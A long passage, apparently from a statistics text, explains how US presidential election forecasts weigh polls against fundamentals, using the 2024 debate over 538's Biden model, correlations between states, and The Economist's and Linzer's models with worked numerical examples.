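In 2024, how far to trust fundamentals became part of the argument over whether President Biden should run again. On 11 June, FiveThirtyEight, by then called 538 and part of ABC News, launched a new model built by G. Elliott Morris, who had worked on The Economist's 2020 forecast. ABC News' *Trump, Biden tied in 538's new election forecast* (2024) reported that Trump had a slight edge in the polls while the fundamentals favoured Biden.

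Biden's polls fell after he performed badly in a debate in late June, but 538's forecast for him improved. By mid-July he was winning 526 of its 1,000 simulated elections, according to Decision Desk HQ's *Biden's odds best since May in new 538 model*. The Economist gave him a 25% chance and Silver gave him 28%. Ron Klain, Biden's former chief of staff, posted the 538 forecast online to rebut people who said the president had no path to victory.

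In a critique on 18 July, Silver compared the parts of 538's national forecast. The polling forecast had Trump ahead by 1.9 points, the fundamentals forecast had Biden ahead by 3.3, and the combined forecast had Biden ahead by 2.6. The combined forecast was therefore 0.7 points from the fundamentals, out of a 5.2-point gap between the fundamentals and the polls, which implies a weight of about 13% on the polls. Silver put the weight at roughly 15%, compared with 70% in his own model. He described the disagreement as one between a "strong prior" and a weak one, and argued that strong priors are dangerous when there is only one election every four years to learn from.

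Silver also found the combination hard to justify by 538's own numbers. 538's published interval for its fundamentals forecast ran from about Trump +20 to Biden +30, wider than the one for its polling forecast. A blend should give more weight to the more reliable source, but 538's seemed to do the opposite. In Wisconsin, the combined forecast was better for Biden than either the polls or the fundamentals. Silver thought the model might contain a bug.

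Morris defended 538's forecast by saying that the economic and political indicators pointed to a Biden win of about 3 points and that the model was "hedging our bets". A source at ABC told Tani (2024), in *The only place Biden is winning*, that 538 gave more weight to incumbency than other forecasters, allowed for larger polling errors and expected more movement before November. The source said that polls had historically moved by 7 or 8 points between that stage of the campaign and the election. 538 had tried several models and chosen the one that did best on past elections. In its launch methodology, 538 gave another reason for keeping some weight on fundamentals even on Election Day: in past elections, including 2020, their errors had tended to offset the errors in the polls. But 538 itself called this a coincidence, so it may not recur in the next election.

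Gelman offered a partial defence in *polling averages and political forecasts* (2024). Reading a polling average as a forecast assumes no drift and no polling error, and The Economist gave Trump a 75% chance largely because its forecast allowed little drift. To show how strong the assumption of little drift is, Gelman asks readers to imagine the time when Dukakis was polling at 52% of the two-party vote. Few people who remember that election would want to have given him a 75% chance of winning at that point.

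Gelman also objects to the idea that 538 chose a low weight for the polls. In a comment under *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast*, he explains that the weight in such a model follows from the assumed sizes of drift, polling error and error in the fundamentals, and is not set directly.

The formula supports him, and 538's published figures show how it could happen. Its launch methodology gave the fundamentals a standard deviation of about 6 points. It also reported that the margin in state polls had typically moved about 9 points between 160 days before an election and the vote, and that polls in competitive states missed the final margin by about 3.8 points. Treating all three as standard deviations on the margin gives

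K = 36 / (36 + 81 + 14.4) ≈ 0.27.

The polls received little weight relative to the prior, mainly because the model allowed for so much drift. The prior was not especially tight, so its scale alone does not explain the low weight.

Large allowances for error also explain why 538's forecast relied on the fundamentals but remained uncertain about the winner. If a forecaster doubles both the prior scale and the polls' standard deviation in the running example, K stays at 0.58 and the forecast stays at 51.2%, but the forecast's standard deviation doubles to 3.9 points and the Democrat's chance of winning falls from 73% to 62%. Silver objected to the width because 538 gave Biden a 14% chance of winning the popular vote by at least 10 points, compared with 1.4% in Silver's own model. He argued that if neither source is informative in July, the forecaster should wait to publish. Gelman sees a forecast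 near 50% in July as a useful way to tell readers that the outcome is unknown.

Biden withdrew on 21 July, so nobody can check the forecast against a result. 538 took the model offline and brought it back a month later with Harris winning 58 times out of 100. *538's model mystery* (Semafor, 2024) reported that the company had changed the model and that people inside ABC disagreed about how much to explain.

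538 published its explanation on 28 August, describing the old model as "technically working as designed". On 21 July, Trump led Pennsylvania polls by 3.9 points, and the fundamentals had Biden winning the state by 1. Given the uncertainty in each, 538 calculated that the polls should have received about 74% of the weight, for a forecast of Trump +2.6. The model actually forecast Trump +0.3, which corresponds to a weight of about 27% on the polls. 538 traced the difference to how the model estimated all the states together, using links between states taken from the fundamentals forecast.

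In this account, 538 concedes Silver's main point, that the forecast followed the fundamentals more than their stated reliability justified. But the account is hard to reconcile with the June methodology. The June figures imply that the fundamentals are more precise than early polls, and so that the polls should get a low weight, while the August explanation treats the fundamentals as the less precise source. Either way, the model passed its tests on past elections and then surprised its makers when polls and fundamentals disagreed. In response, 538 switched to the weighted average described earlier, in which the weight is explicit.

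### Choosing the scale

The most direct way to set the prior's width is to use the size of past errors, either from published forecasts or from leave-one-out tests, such as the 2.6 points that Morris's team measured over 18 elections. Even if that test were perfectly fair, 18 elections would be too few to estimate the width precisely. For independent, normally distributed errors, an observed 2.6 is consistent with a true value from about 2.0 to 3.8 points, using a 95% interval. In the running example with the sources in disagreement, these limits give the Democrat a 65% and a 77% chance of winning. Because leave-one-out tests tend to understate a model's errors, the upper half of the range is the safer choice.

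Coverage tests check the finished forecast instead of the prior. The forecaster fits the model to past campaigns and counts how often the results fall inside the stated intervals, as Linzer did, or compares the stated chances of winning with how often candidates won. Comparing chances with wins is a weak test when there are few elections. Gelman and colleagues give the example of ten independent events, each with a forecast probability of 70%. The standard error of the success rate is about 14 points, so any rate between roughly 50% and 90% would be consistent with good calibration.

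538 tested its revised model on the elections from 2000 to 2020. Candidates to whom it gave a 70% chance in a state won 74% of the time, and those with a 30% chance won 22%. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), was 0.033. Giving every candidate a 50% chance would score 0.25. The model's score overstates its skill because most states are easy to predict. A forecaster who got 40 safe states exactly right and averaged a mediocre 0.15 on the other 11 races would also score about 0.03.

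A model can also pass a coverage test with the wrong prior scale. The width of an interval depends on the prior scale, the drift and the shared polling error, so a prior that is too wide can offset an assumed polling error that is too small. Linzer's model appears to be an example. Such a model will do well on average until the polls and the fundamentals disagree, when it will give the polls the wrong weight. It is better to estimate each error from its own data first, then use coverage to check the total.

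In a prior predictive check, the forecaster simulates elections from the prior alone and checks whether they look like real ones. This can expose implausible settings before any result is known. If the fundamentals forecast an even race in a state, the 7.9-point scale that Linzer used for his early forecasts implies a 21% chance that one candidate gets at least 60% of the two-party vote. The chance falls to 7% with a scale of 5.6 points and 0.1% with a scale of 3. Few people who follow elections would accept a one-in-five chance of such a lopsided result in a state expected to be even. A scale chosen to repair coverage can therefore fail this check, which is another reason to repair the polling error directly.

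The same simulation can include polls. Sixty days before the election in the running example, the polling average should fall within about 5.4 points of the fundamentals forecast 95% of the time if the prior scale is 1 point, within 7.8 points if it is 3, and within 12.8 points if it is 6. The observed gap of 3 points is consistent with all three scales, so one race's polls provide almost no evidence about which is right. A gap of 7 points would be evidence against the 1-point scale.

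The Economist's modellers relied heavily on judgements of this kind. Heidemanns and colleagues wanted to avoid intervals that were unjustifiably narrow, such as a 95% interval of 51% to 52% for Biden's share in Florida, or unjustifiably wide, such as 40% to 60%. For 2024, Gelman, Goodrich and Han fitted the revised model to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 campaigns and to the polls then available for 2024. They checked both the forecast's level and how it moved as polls arrived. If the chance of winning regularly swung from 90% to 10%, the model would be allowing for too little change, because a sound forecast already accounts for possible later swings. They set the random-walk scale high enough to permit plausible changes over six months and low enough for the early forecasts to be informative.

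*Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* argues that checking a model against expectations is useful, even though it looks circular. Nobody can hold 50 linked state forecasts in mind at once or foresee how a model will react to months of new polls, so the check finds errors that the modellers would recognize once they saw them. That is a good reason to check, but when the check includes the current year's polls, those polls can influence the prior scale as well as the likelihood, and the forecast then counts them twice. Forecasters can reduce the problem by setting the scale from earlier elections and using the current campaign only to look for malfunctions.

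Reputation may also influence the choice of width. In August 2020, when Silver ran FiveThirtyEight, its 95% interval for the margin in Florida was 32 points wide, while that of The Economist, whose forecast Morris helped produce, was 22. In July 2024, with Morris in charge, 538's interval for Pennsylvania was 35 points wide, and Silver called it too wide. Gelman conjectures that running the best-known forecast made each of them more cautious. Part of the contrast arises because the 2024 forecast came a month earlier in the campaign and Silver had reasons to think that 2020 was unusually unpredictable.

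## How correlation between states changes the strength of the prior

A prior scale of 5.6 points is wide enough for a state's polls to move its forecast substantially. The prior on the national vote may be much tighter, because the national vote is an average over states, and errors that are unrelated from one state to the next mostly cancel in an average. The width of the national prior therefore also depends on the correlation between the states' errors. A forecaster who sets only the state scales still assumes some correlation, usually without noticing.

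### From one state to the country

Imagine S states of equal size. In each, the prior for the Election Day vote has standard deviation s, and the errors in any two states have correlation ρ. The variance of the national average is the sum of S variances of s² and S(S − 1) covariances of ρs², all divided by S², which simplifies to

national variance = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/S)

If the state errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the national variance is s²/S, which keeps shrinking as the number of states grows. If the errors are perfectly correlated, ρ is 1 and the national forecast is as uncertain as the forecast for any single state. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, the variance never falls below ρs², however many states there are, just as averaging polls never removes the error they share.

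Linzer gives every state an independent prior. At his precision of 20, a scale of 5.6 points for each state implies a national scale of 5.6/√50, or about 0.8 points. Weighting the states by turnout raises this only to about 1.1. No fundamentals forecast has been accurate enough to justify a prior that tight. Abramowitz's published forecasts, the best long record available, missed by 1.9 points on average.

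The table shows the national scale that a state scale of 5.6 points produces at several correlations. The last column gives the state scale needed at each correlation for a national scale of 3 points.

| Correlation between states (ρ) | National scale if the state scale is 5.6 points | State scale needed for a national scale of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 points | 21.2 points |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
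| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Lauderdale and Linzer later estimated the uncertainty at about 3.6 points for a national forecast and 5.1 for a state forecast, which implies a correlation between states of roughly 0.5. With that correlation, Linzer's state scale would have implied a national scale five times as wide as the one he used.

Correlation between states makes a large difference even before any polls arrive. Linzer's later forecast for 2008 had Obama at 54.3% of the national vote. Under independent priors, McCain had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning the popular vote. With the same state scales and a correlation of 0.5, his chance would have been about 1 in 7.

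Correlation also changes what the model makes of the polls. Suppose that 60 days before an election the polls are 3 points above the fundamentals forecast in every state. Opinion drifts by 0.2 points a day, in all states together, and the polls have no shared error, as in Linzer's model. For a gap that is the same everywhere, the prior variance in the formula for K is the national one. With independent priors,

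K = 0.63 / (0.63 + 2.4 + 0.25) ≈ 0.19

and the forecast rises by 0.6 points. With a correlation of 0.5, K is 0.86 and the forecast rises by 2.6 points. Under independent priors, a miss in the same direction in all 50 states is an enormous coincidence, so the model attributes most of the gap to a temporary national swing that will fade by November.

This tendency did no harm in Linzer's replay of 2008 because the national forecast towards which the projections rose was nearly right. If that forecast had been several points too high, the model would have kept wrongly projecting a recovery until too little time remained for one.

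### The odds of winning the Electoral College

Suppose a candidate needs to win three states and has an even chance in each, regardless of how the states are correlated. The chance of winning all three is one in eight if the states are independent, one in four if their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, and one in two if the states always move together.

Correlation between states lowers a favourite's chance of winning. A candidate with a 70% chance in each of seven states, who needs any four of them, wins 87% of the time if the states are independent and 70% of the time if one candidate always wins all seven. A forecaster who ignores correlation therefore overstates the favourite's chances, even if every state probability is right.

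Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025), in *The Comovement of Voter Preferences*, estimated how support moved together across states in the 2024 election, using that year's polls, economic data and prices for each state's result on the betting site Polymarket. In their simulations as of 25 October, Trump had an 84.2% chance of winning. When they set the correlations to zero and left each state's probability unchanged, his chance rose to 96.8%, so the 12.6-point difference came from correlation alone. Trump's win can't show which figure was better, since both made him a strong favourite.

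Which states move together also matters. Harris had the same chance of winning Pennsylvania as of winning North Carolina, about 11% to 12%. In the simulations where she won Pennsylvania, she almost always won Michigan and Wisconsin, but in those where she won North Carolina, she was only likely to win them. Pennsylvania was the most pivotal state because of its number of electors and how closely it moved with other states. Michigan, also a large state with a close race, was among the least pivotal.

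These correlations come only from the 2024 campaign, so they may partly reflect how different states reacted to Harris replacing Biden.

Polling errors, like the prior, need to be modeled as correlated across states. On Election Day in 2008, Linzer's model gave Obama between 338 and 387 electoral votes with 95% probability, and he won 365. *Why forecast an election that's too close to call* (2024) reports that The Economist's 2020 model, which had correlated errors, gave Biden between 259 and 415. He won 306, which a range as narrow as Linzer's, centered on the middle of that forecast, would have missed. By Election Day the prior has little influence in states with many polls, so most of the difference in width must come from shared polling errors.

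Forecasters disagree about whether they need to model correlation between states. Of the nine forecasts for 2024 that Reuning and Dooley compared, five included it, three did not, and one was unclear. Decision Desk HQ, for example, sorted states into ten regions using demographic, geographic and political data, and gave each region its own error in the simulations.

### What goes wrong when correlations are too low

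FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model included correlations between states, but some of them looked wrong. Late in the campaign, Gelman analysed its 40,000 simulated elections in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020). Trump's vote shares in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had a correlation of 0.81, which seemed reasonable, but the correlation was only 0.03 for New Jersey and Alaska and −0.42 for Washington and Mississippi. Trump was less likely to win Alaska in simulations where he won New Jersey (58%) than in those where he lost it (80%).

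Gelman's explanation was that the modellers had measured how similar states are, when they needed to measure how forecast errors in different states are correlated. Mississippi and Washington have little in common politically, but a late national swing or a failure common to most polls would usually cause forecast errors in the same direction in both.

He also suspected that low correlations had made the state forecasts too wide. When state errors cancel in the national average, a modeller has to raise the state scales to get a sensible amount of national uncertainty, as the last column of the table shows. That would explain why the model treated a Trump win in California as possible and gave Biden a 2% chance in Alabama.

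Silver replied that his correlations came from data on individual voters and that Gelman's examples were "more debatable than wrong". Gelman conceded part of the point, since polls in 2016 had erred towards Clinton in some states and towards Trump in others. Some readers of Gelman's post argued that a huge upset in one state might have a purely local cause. That is plausible for a small surprise, but if a candidate beats expectations by 10 points in New Jersey, the reasons probably affect other states too.

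The Economist's model had the opposite weakness and seemed too certain in states with few polls. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* (2020), Gelman noted that FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance in South Dakota, while The Economist gave him less than 1%. The Economist had only one poll of the state, but its model also used national polls and the state's past position. Gelman thought FiveThirtyEight's intervals for such states were too wide, but he found it suspicious that his own model was about as certain in Vermont as in heavily polled Florida.

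The same post gives enough numbers to estimate the correlation between states in the finished forecast. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points for the national vote and 1.2 to 2.1 points for a state's position relative to the nation. If these two parts are independent, the correlation between two typical states is between about 0.3 and 0.6.

### How The Economist builds its correlation matrix

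Kremp's 2016 version of Linzer's model replaced the independent state priors with correlated ones. The Economist's later model also uses correlated priors, which it sets with a correlation matrix that has one number for each pair of states.

Han and colleagues describe the ingredients in the August 2026 version of their paper. The modellers compare states on past Democratic vote share, population, density, racial composition, education, age, urbanization and the share of white evangelical voters. States with similar profiles get high correlations. The modellers then change every negative correlation to zero, which rules out cases like Washington and Mississippi. Finally, they blend the result, R, with a second matrix, R₁, that represents a uniform national swing:

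λR + (1 − λ)R₁, with λ = 0.75

In a perfectly uniform swing, every pair of states has a correlation of 1, so a pair with correlation r in the first matrix ends up with a correlation of 0.75r + 0.25. Two states that are uncorrelated in the first matrix get 0.25, and two with a correlation of 0.9 get about 0.93. Since no pair falls below 0.25, the national scale is always at least half the state scale. With Linzer's independent priors, the national scale was about a seventh of the state scale.

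Heidemanns and colleagues say they adjusted the details until the model produced reasonable national and state swings. They used a scaled version of the same matrix for the polling errors. In the model, similar states therefore shared both changes in opinion and polling errors. This is a convenient assumption, but two states with similar voters can have very different polling industries. Just before the 2020 vote, *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020) listed the state correlations among the model's known problems.

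*Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* reports that Gelman, Goodrich and Han estimated the correlations of polling errors and of opinion trends more carefully for 2024. In a reply to a reader there, Gelman says that state polling errors are correlated strongly enough that, even on Election Day, the polls' average national error is uncertain by about 2.5 points. If the state errors were independent, each with a scale of 2.5 points, that uncertainty would be less than 0.4 points.

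The revised model still has no correlation between polling errors in one election and the next, although the modellers had found that a state's polls tend to err in the same direction in consecutive elections. They assumed that pollsters would try to correct their mistakes, and acknowledged that they might be discarding useful information.

### Changing the blend in a replay of 2016

The value of λ, which sets the minimum correlation between states, is a rule of thumb, and Han and colleagues write that nobody had systematically validated this part of the model. They tested it on the 2016 campaign, 14 days before the election, by changing λ from 0.75 to 0.51 and to 0.99. At 0.51, every pair of states has a correlation of at least 0.49. At 0.99, the minimum is 0.01, and states move together only if they are similar.

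If the correlations in R averaged 0.3, for example, a state scale of 5.6 points would give a national prior with a scale of 4.5 points at λ = 0.51, 3.9 at 0.75 and 3.2 at 0.99. Changing only λ therefore greatly changes how much weight the national fundamentals forecast gets, while each state's own prior stays the same.

Correlation between states matters for the 2016 data because the fundamentals implied a close race while the polls had Clinton clearly ahead, and this gap runs in the same direction in most states. The model can account for the gap by moving the trend in all states towards the polls or by attributing it to errors in the polls.

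The prior penalizes a shift shared by all states less when the states are more strongly correlated. Its probability density falls as state results move away from the fundamentals forecast, with distance measured using the covariances between states. If all 50 states shift by 3 points and each has a prior standard deviation of 5.6 points, the density is about 1/1,300 of its maximum when the states are independent, but about three quarters of its maximum when the correlation between them is 0.5.

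When Han and colleagues reduced the uniform part of the matrix, some of the gap moved into the terms for interview mode and for the population polled, and when they increased it, the reverse happened. Those terms correct for differences between, say, telephone and online polls, but each mode and population occurs in many states, so the terms can also account for a national shift. In the paper's experiment with a built-in polling bias, by contrast, most of the change went into the polling-error term.

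The reallocation matters because the forecast leaves these terms out. If the model treats 1 point of Clinton's lead as an effect of online polling, the forecast leaves out that point. The estimated mode effect also no longer measures how online polls differ from telephone polls. Han and colleagues conclude that the model needs information from outside the polls to separate the mode effect from support for Clinton.

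Their electoral vote result is harder to interpret. They report that more weight on demographic similarity gives a smoother distribution with fatter tails, while more weight on the uniform swing gives one that is "much more concentrated". The formula above suggests the opposite, because raising the correlation while keeping the state scales fixed makes the national vote more uncertain, which should spread out the electoral votes.

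There are two ways to reconcile them. A uniform swing makes states flip in a nearly fixed order, so the simulated elections bunch at a few electoral-vote totals, whereas regional swings produce many more combinations, and "concentrated" may describe that bunching. Alternatively, the national scale may stay fixed while λ changes. The state scales would then have to grow as the correlations fall, which would put more states in play and fatten the tails. Before applying the finding to another model, a forecaster should check whether that model holds the national scale or the state scales constant.

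### One surprising poll in one state

Correlation also determines how much a poll in one state changes the forecasts for other states. To measure this, Han and colleagues added an invented 800-person poll at 60 days before the 2016 election, in each of the 50 states, one at a time. Each poll was 5 points better for the Democrat than the model's Election Day forecast for that state if the forecast had the Democrat losing, and 5 points worse if it had the Democrat winning.

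Han and colleagues compared the results with each state's "centrality", the sum of its covariances with all the other states. Estimates for more central states moved further in response to their own invented poll. Those polls also moved the estimates for other states more, especially the states most strongly linked to the one polled. They conclude that the covariance matrix does more to transmit shocks than to stabilize the estimates.

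In the simplest case, where only one state has polls and every state has the same prior standard deviation, another state's forecast changes by the polled state's change times the correlation between the two. If a poll raises the Democrat's forecast by 1 point in its own state, the forecast rises by about 0.9 points in a very similar state and 0.25 points in a completely different one. Polls in the other states reduce these changes but don't remove them.

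If presidential polls have a typical error of 2.5 points, as Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate, and errors are normally distributed, about one poll in 22 misses by at least 5 points. Kremp's 2016 model included 960 state polls by 3 November, so a campaign with that many polls would produce more than 40 such misses. Most would be in states with other polls, which limits the damage, and they would not all be in the same direction.

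The transmission is a problem because pollsters concentrate on competitive states instead of choosing states at random. The competitive states then have a large influence on the forecasts for states that pollsters ignore, and the size of that influence depends on λ and on the demographic variables in R. The same mechanism also makes sparse polling usable, as in Indiana in the summer of 2008.

An earlier test by The Economist's modellers suggests that the estimate for a heavily polled state can still follow that state's polls. In October 2020, they added 4 points to Biden's share in every Pennsylvania poll and refitted the model, and his estimated support there rose by about 3 points. They considered this reasonable because all the polls in a state could be wrong together. But the estimates barely differed when they fitted the model with only state polls and then with only national polls.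 Gelman could not fully explain why doubling the data added so little precision.

Han and colleagues recommend loosening the matrix and allowing for polling errors that do not average to zero, but they doubt that these adjustments are enough. Their more ambitious proposal is to build state estimates up from demographic groups with multilevel regression and poststratification, as Enns and colleagues did for presidential approval. Two states would then have similar forecasts because similar people live in them, and the model would rely less on a hand-tuned matrix for information about similarity. It would still need a correlation for errors that affect every group, such as a late national swing.

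## Why the estimated trend runs past the fundamentals forecast

The estimated trend almost never meets the fundamentals forecast on Election Day, even though the reverse random walk starts from that forecast. The trend line stays on the side where the polls are. Han and colleagues call this overshoot in the first version of their paper.

Running past the fundamentals forecast can mean three things. Today's estimated support can lie beyond it, towards the polls. The Election Day forecast can also lie beyond it in that direction. Or the Election Day forecast can fall outside the range between the polls and the fundamentals. Whenever polls and fundamentals differ, averaging them is enough to produce the first two results. It can't produce the third, because an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so a forecast outside that range must come from something else in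 the model.

### How a model divides the gap

In the running example, the polls average 52.5% sixty days before the election and the fundamentals forecast is 49.5%. The 3-point gap is the sum of four parts:

gap = (result − fundamentals forecast) + (support today − result) + (shared polling error) + (sampling error)

The polls show only the total gap, but the forecaster has already assumed how large each part usually is. If the parts are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the best estimate of each part is the gap multiplied by that part's share of the total variance.

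| Part of the gap | Variance | Share of the total | Points out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the fundamentals forecast | 9 | 57% | 1.7 |
| Opinion that will drift back by Election Day | 2.4 | 15% | 0.5 |
| Shared polling error | 4 | 26% | 0.8 |
| Sampling error | 0.25 | 2% | under 0.1 |

The share for the fundamentals is K, the weight on the polls. Estimated support today is 49.5% plus the 1.7 and 0.5 points, or about 51.7%. The 0.5 points fade by Election Day, so the forecast is 51.2%.

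The trend would fall all the way to 49.5% only if the model attributed none of the gap to error in the fundamentals forecast. That requires a prior scale of zero, which treats the forecast as exact. Even then, today's trend would be about 50.6%, because the model would still attribute part of the gap to a temporary change in opinion.

The two kinds of overshoot also change in opposite directions as the election approaches. With the same polls 200 days out, today's trend would be 51.9% and the forecast 50.8%. On Election Day both would be 51.5%. A plot from the spring can therefore show a trend far above the fundamentals and a forecast close to them.

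These estimates are uncertain. In the running example, the polls are 3 points above the fundamentals forecast, but there is a 19% chance that the Democrat's result falls below it.

### Ordinary gaps and prior-data conflict

A 3-point gap is unremarkable because the four variances add up to 15.65, which gives the gap a standard deviation of about 4 points. Prior-data conflict means a gap much larger than a forecaster would expect from the stated errors.

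The 1976 election illustrates a large conflict between polls and fundamentals. According to *polling averages and political forecasts*, Jimmy Carter led by 30 points in the polls but barely beat Gerald Ford. Suppose that he had this lead, about 65% of the two-party vote, 110 days before the election, and that the fundamentals forecast was 50%. With the running example's scales, the model's standard deviation for the gap between the polls and the fundamentals forecast is about 4.2 points, so a 15-point gap is 3.6 standard deviations. The formula gives a forecast of about 58%, but Carter won with about 51%.

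Most of that miss comes from assuming that opinion moves slowly. If the random-walk scale is 0.5 points a day, as Lock and Gelman's old Gallup data imply, the gap is only 2.3 standard deviations and the forecast is 53.3%. An implausibly large overshoot can therefore mean that the model allows too little drift, rather than that the fundamentals are wrong.

A model built only from normal distributions divides a 10-point gap between the polls and the fundamentals forecast in the same proportions as a 3-point gap. A distribution with longer tails, such as Student's t, changes this because it makes very large errors more plausible. If the prior in the running example is a t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a scale of 3 points, the forecast moves 60% of the way to the polls when the gap is 3 points and 74% of the way when it is 10 points. The fundamentals get less weight as the gap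 widens, so the overshoot grows.

If the forecaster instead gives the long-tailed distribution to the shared polling error, the model treats a large gap between the polls and the fundamentals mostly as polling error. The choice of tails therefore determines which source the model gives less weight when the two conflict badly.

The shape of the tails also affects confidence. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, a candidate whose forecast is three standard deviations above a tie has a 99.9% chance of winning under a normal distribution and 98% under the t distribution. Gelman adds that changing the error terms inside the model would have a smaller effect, since the final forecast combines many of them.

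### Clinton in 2016

In 2016 the fundamentals implied a close race, while the polls had Clinton ahead for most of the campaign. On 3 November, five days before the vote, the fundamentals forecast in Kremp's model put her national share at 48.6%. The six national polls added that day averaged 50.8%. The model pulled its forecast only part of the way back towards the fundamentals.

His settings explain why. Each state's prior had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, with a correlation of 0.5 between states, which implies a national standard deviation of about 4 points. The shared polling error had a standard deviation of only about 1 point in a close state. Because so little time was left for drift, the polls got over 90% of the weight. Applying the one-state formula to the national vote gives a forecast of about 50.6%, an overshoot of 2 points. Clinton won about 51.1% of the two-party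 vote, so the fundamentals had been too low and the overshoot improved the national forecast.

The same settings produced the opposite outcome in Pennsylvania. Obama had done about 0.8 points better there than nationally in 2012, which put the fundamentals forecast at 49.4%. Five Pennsylvania polls that Kremp added on 2 and 3 November averaged 52.2%. Without the state's links to other states, the formula gives Clinton a forecast of 52.0% and a 90% chance of winning, but she got 49.6%.

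The formula assigns about 2.6 points of the 2.8-point gap to the fundamentals and about 0.1 to shared polling error. The fundamentals actually missed by 0.2 points and the polls by 2.6, although some of the polls' miss may have come from voters changing their minds late. If Kremp had assumed a shared polling error of 2.5 points instead of 1, the forecast would still have been 51.6%, but Clinton's chance of winning the state would have been 74%.

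Heidemanns and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted The Economist's 2020 model to the 2016 polls. The model overrated Clinton in Michigan and other Midwestern states, which they attribute to errors in the state polls. They argue that the model's several error terms at least made it less certain than a plain polling average.

### Forecasts outside the range of polls and fundamentals

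In Indiana in 2008, the forecast moved away from the fundamentals after the polling data ended. Two months before the election, Obama's estimated support there was slightly above the fundamentals forecast of about 45%, but in most other states his support was below the fundamentals forecast. The national component of Linzer's model was therefore negative. It had to return to zero by Election Day, which raised the Indiana forecast further.

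Suppose that estimated support in Indiana is 46% and the national part is −2 points, so the state part is 48%. By Election Day the national part has returned to zero, which adds 2 points, while the prior pulls the state part towards 45%, say by half a point. The forecast is then 47.5%, above both the polls and the fundamentals.

In Florida, where Obama was polling below the fundamentals, the same recovery moved the forecast towards them. Both movements were in the right direction, and Linzer credits the polls with correcting most of the 5.5-point error in Indiana's fundamentals forecast. But the correction depended on Obama's national shortfall being temporary. If it had been permanent, the forecast recovery would have added 2 unjustified points in every state, including Indiana.

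The stranger case is 538's July 2024 forecast for Wisconsin, which had Biden doing better than either source did. The numbers that Silver reported make sense once the national vote is separate from Wisconsin's position relative to the nation:

| | National margin | Wisconsin relative to the nation | Wisconsin margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | Biden +3.3 | 3.1 points worse for Biden | Biden +0.2 |
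| Polls | Trump +1.9 | 0.8 points worse for Biden | Trump +2.7 |
| Full forecast | Biden +2.6 | 1.3 points worse for Biden | Biden +1.3 |
| Implied weight on the polls | 13% | 78% | |

The model took the national vote mostly from the fundamentals and Wisconsin's position relative to the nation mostly from the polls. In each case, that source was the more favourable to Biden. Each part of the forecast lies between the polls and the fundamentals, but their sum is more favourable to Biden than either source's forecast for Wisconsin.

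A commenter on Gelman's post *My comments on Nate Silver’s comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* worked through a version of this calculation. Another found that 538's state forecasts best matched a mix of about 80% polls and 20% fundamentals, plus 2.5 points for the Democrats in every state. This fits the same explanation, since the differences between states followed the polls while the overall level did not.

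Morris, who built the model, had said it could push a state outside the range to make the correlations between states match expectations. Gelman guessed the pattern was an artefact of how the model linked the states. He notes in *polling averages and political forecasts* that combining a prior and polls with different correlations can give counterintuitive results, and suggests studying simplified versions of these models to understand them.

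It is reasonable to give polls more weight on the states' relative positions than on the national vote, as Lock and Gelman did for 2008. So a forecast outside the range between the polls and the fundamentals does not prove there is a bug. The weakness in 538's version was that it gave polls only 13% of the weight on the national vote, which its own August review implied was too low.

### Whether models tend to overshoot in one direction

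Han and colleagues report in the October 2025 version of their paper that the estimated trend tends to overshoot the fundamentals forecast. Their only evidence is the 2016 election 90 days before the vote, when the trend overshot towards the Democrat. In the August 2026 version, they describe the same gap as a prior-data conflict.

In 2008 the estimated trend was on the other side of the fundamentals forecast. Obama polled below that forecast in most states for most of the campaign, and the national component of Linzer's model was negative until about four weeks before the election. In July 2024 the polls were also more Republican than the fundamentals forecast, so a trend that followed them would have run past it towards Trump.

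The one-state formula therefore supports the claim only in the sense that the trend lies past the fundamentals forecast, towards the polls, whenever the polls and the forecast differ. The formula does not favour any party. The errors average zero, so before the campaign begins the polls are as likely to land above the fundamentals forecast as below it.

A partisan pattern could still appear if the polls lean one way for several elections. *Aiming your gatling guns in the wrong direction* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, gives the recent record for presidential elections. Polling errors were small in 2008, and in 2012 the polls overstated Republican support. In 2016, 2020 and 2024 they overstated Democratic support, but not in the midterms between them. Models that relied on those polls would have put the trend too far towards the Democrats in all three presidential elections, whether it was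 above or below the fundamentals forecast.

### Convention bumps and missing supporters

Some gaps between polls and fundamentals open suddenly and close within weeks. In 2008, Obama's estimated trend dipped when McCain chose Sarah Palin as his running mate and the Republicans held their convention, and McCain briefly led the national polls.

How much of such a bump ends up in the forecast depends on how the model treats national swings. Linzer sets the national part to zero on Election Day, so a bump that the model assigns to that part disappears from the forecast. Kremp sets it to zero on the day of the last poll, so any swing up to then counts as part of the current level of support in the states, and only the prior pulls it back.

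The one-state formula works more like Kremp's version. If a convention temporarily adds 2 points to the polls, the formula adds 2 × 0.58, or about 1.2 points, to the forecast 60 days before the election. Linzer's approach would remove the whole bump, but it would also remove a lasting national shift. Kremp found that national swings accounted for about 92% of the day-to-day variance in opinion in 2016, so how a model treats them matters much more than how it treats state-specific movements.

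Silver instead subtracts an assumed convention effect from the polls before the model uses them. That works well if the bump is about as large as in past elections. If the convention produces no bump, the adjustment understates the candidate's support.

Part of a bump in the polls may come from differential nonresponse rather than a change in opinion. Heidemanns and colleagues' model estimates this part by comparing pollsters that adjust for party with those that don't.

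Suppose that after a convention the polls that adjust for party average 50.5% for the Democrat, while an equal number that don't adjust average 52.5%. A model without the nonresponse term would average them all to 51.5%, and the extra point would raise the forecast by about 0.6 points 60 days before the election. With the term, the trend stays near 50.5%. The correction fails if the people who stop answering differ from other members of their party, because weighting by party then gives more weight to respondents who don't represent them.

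### Building a polling bias into the model

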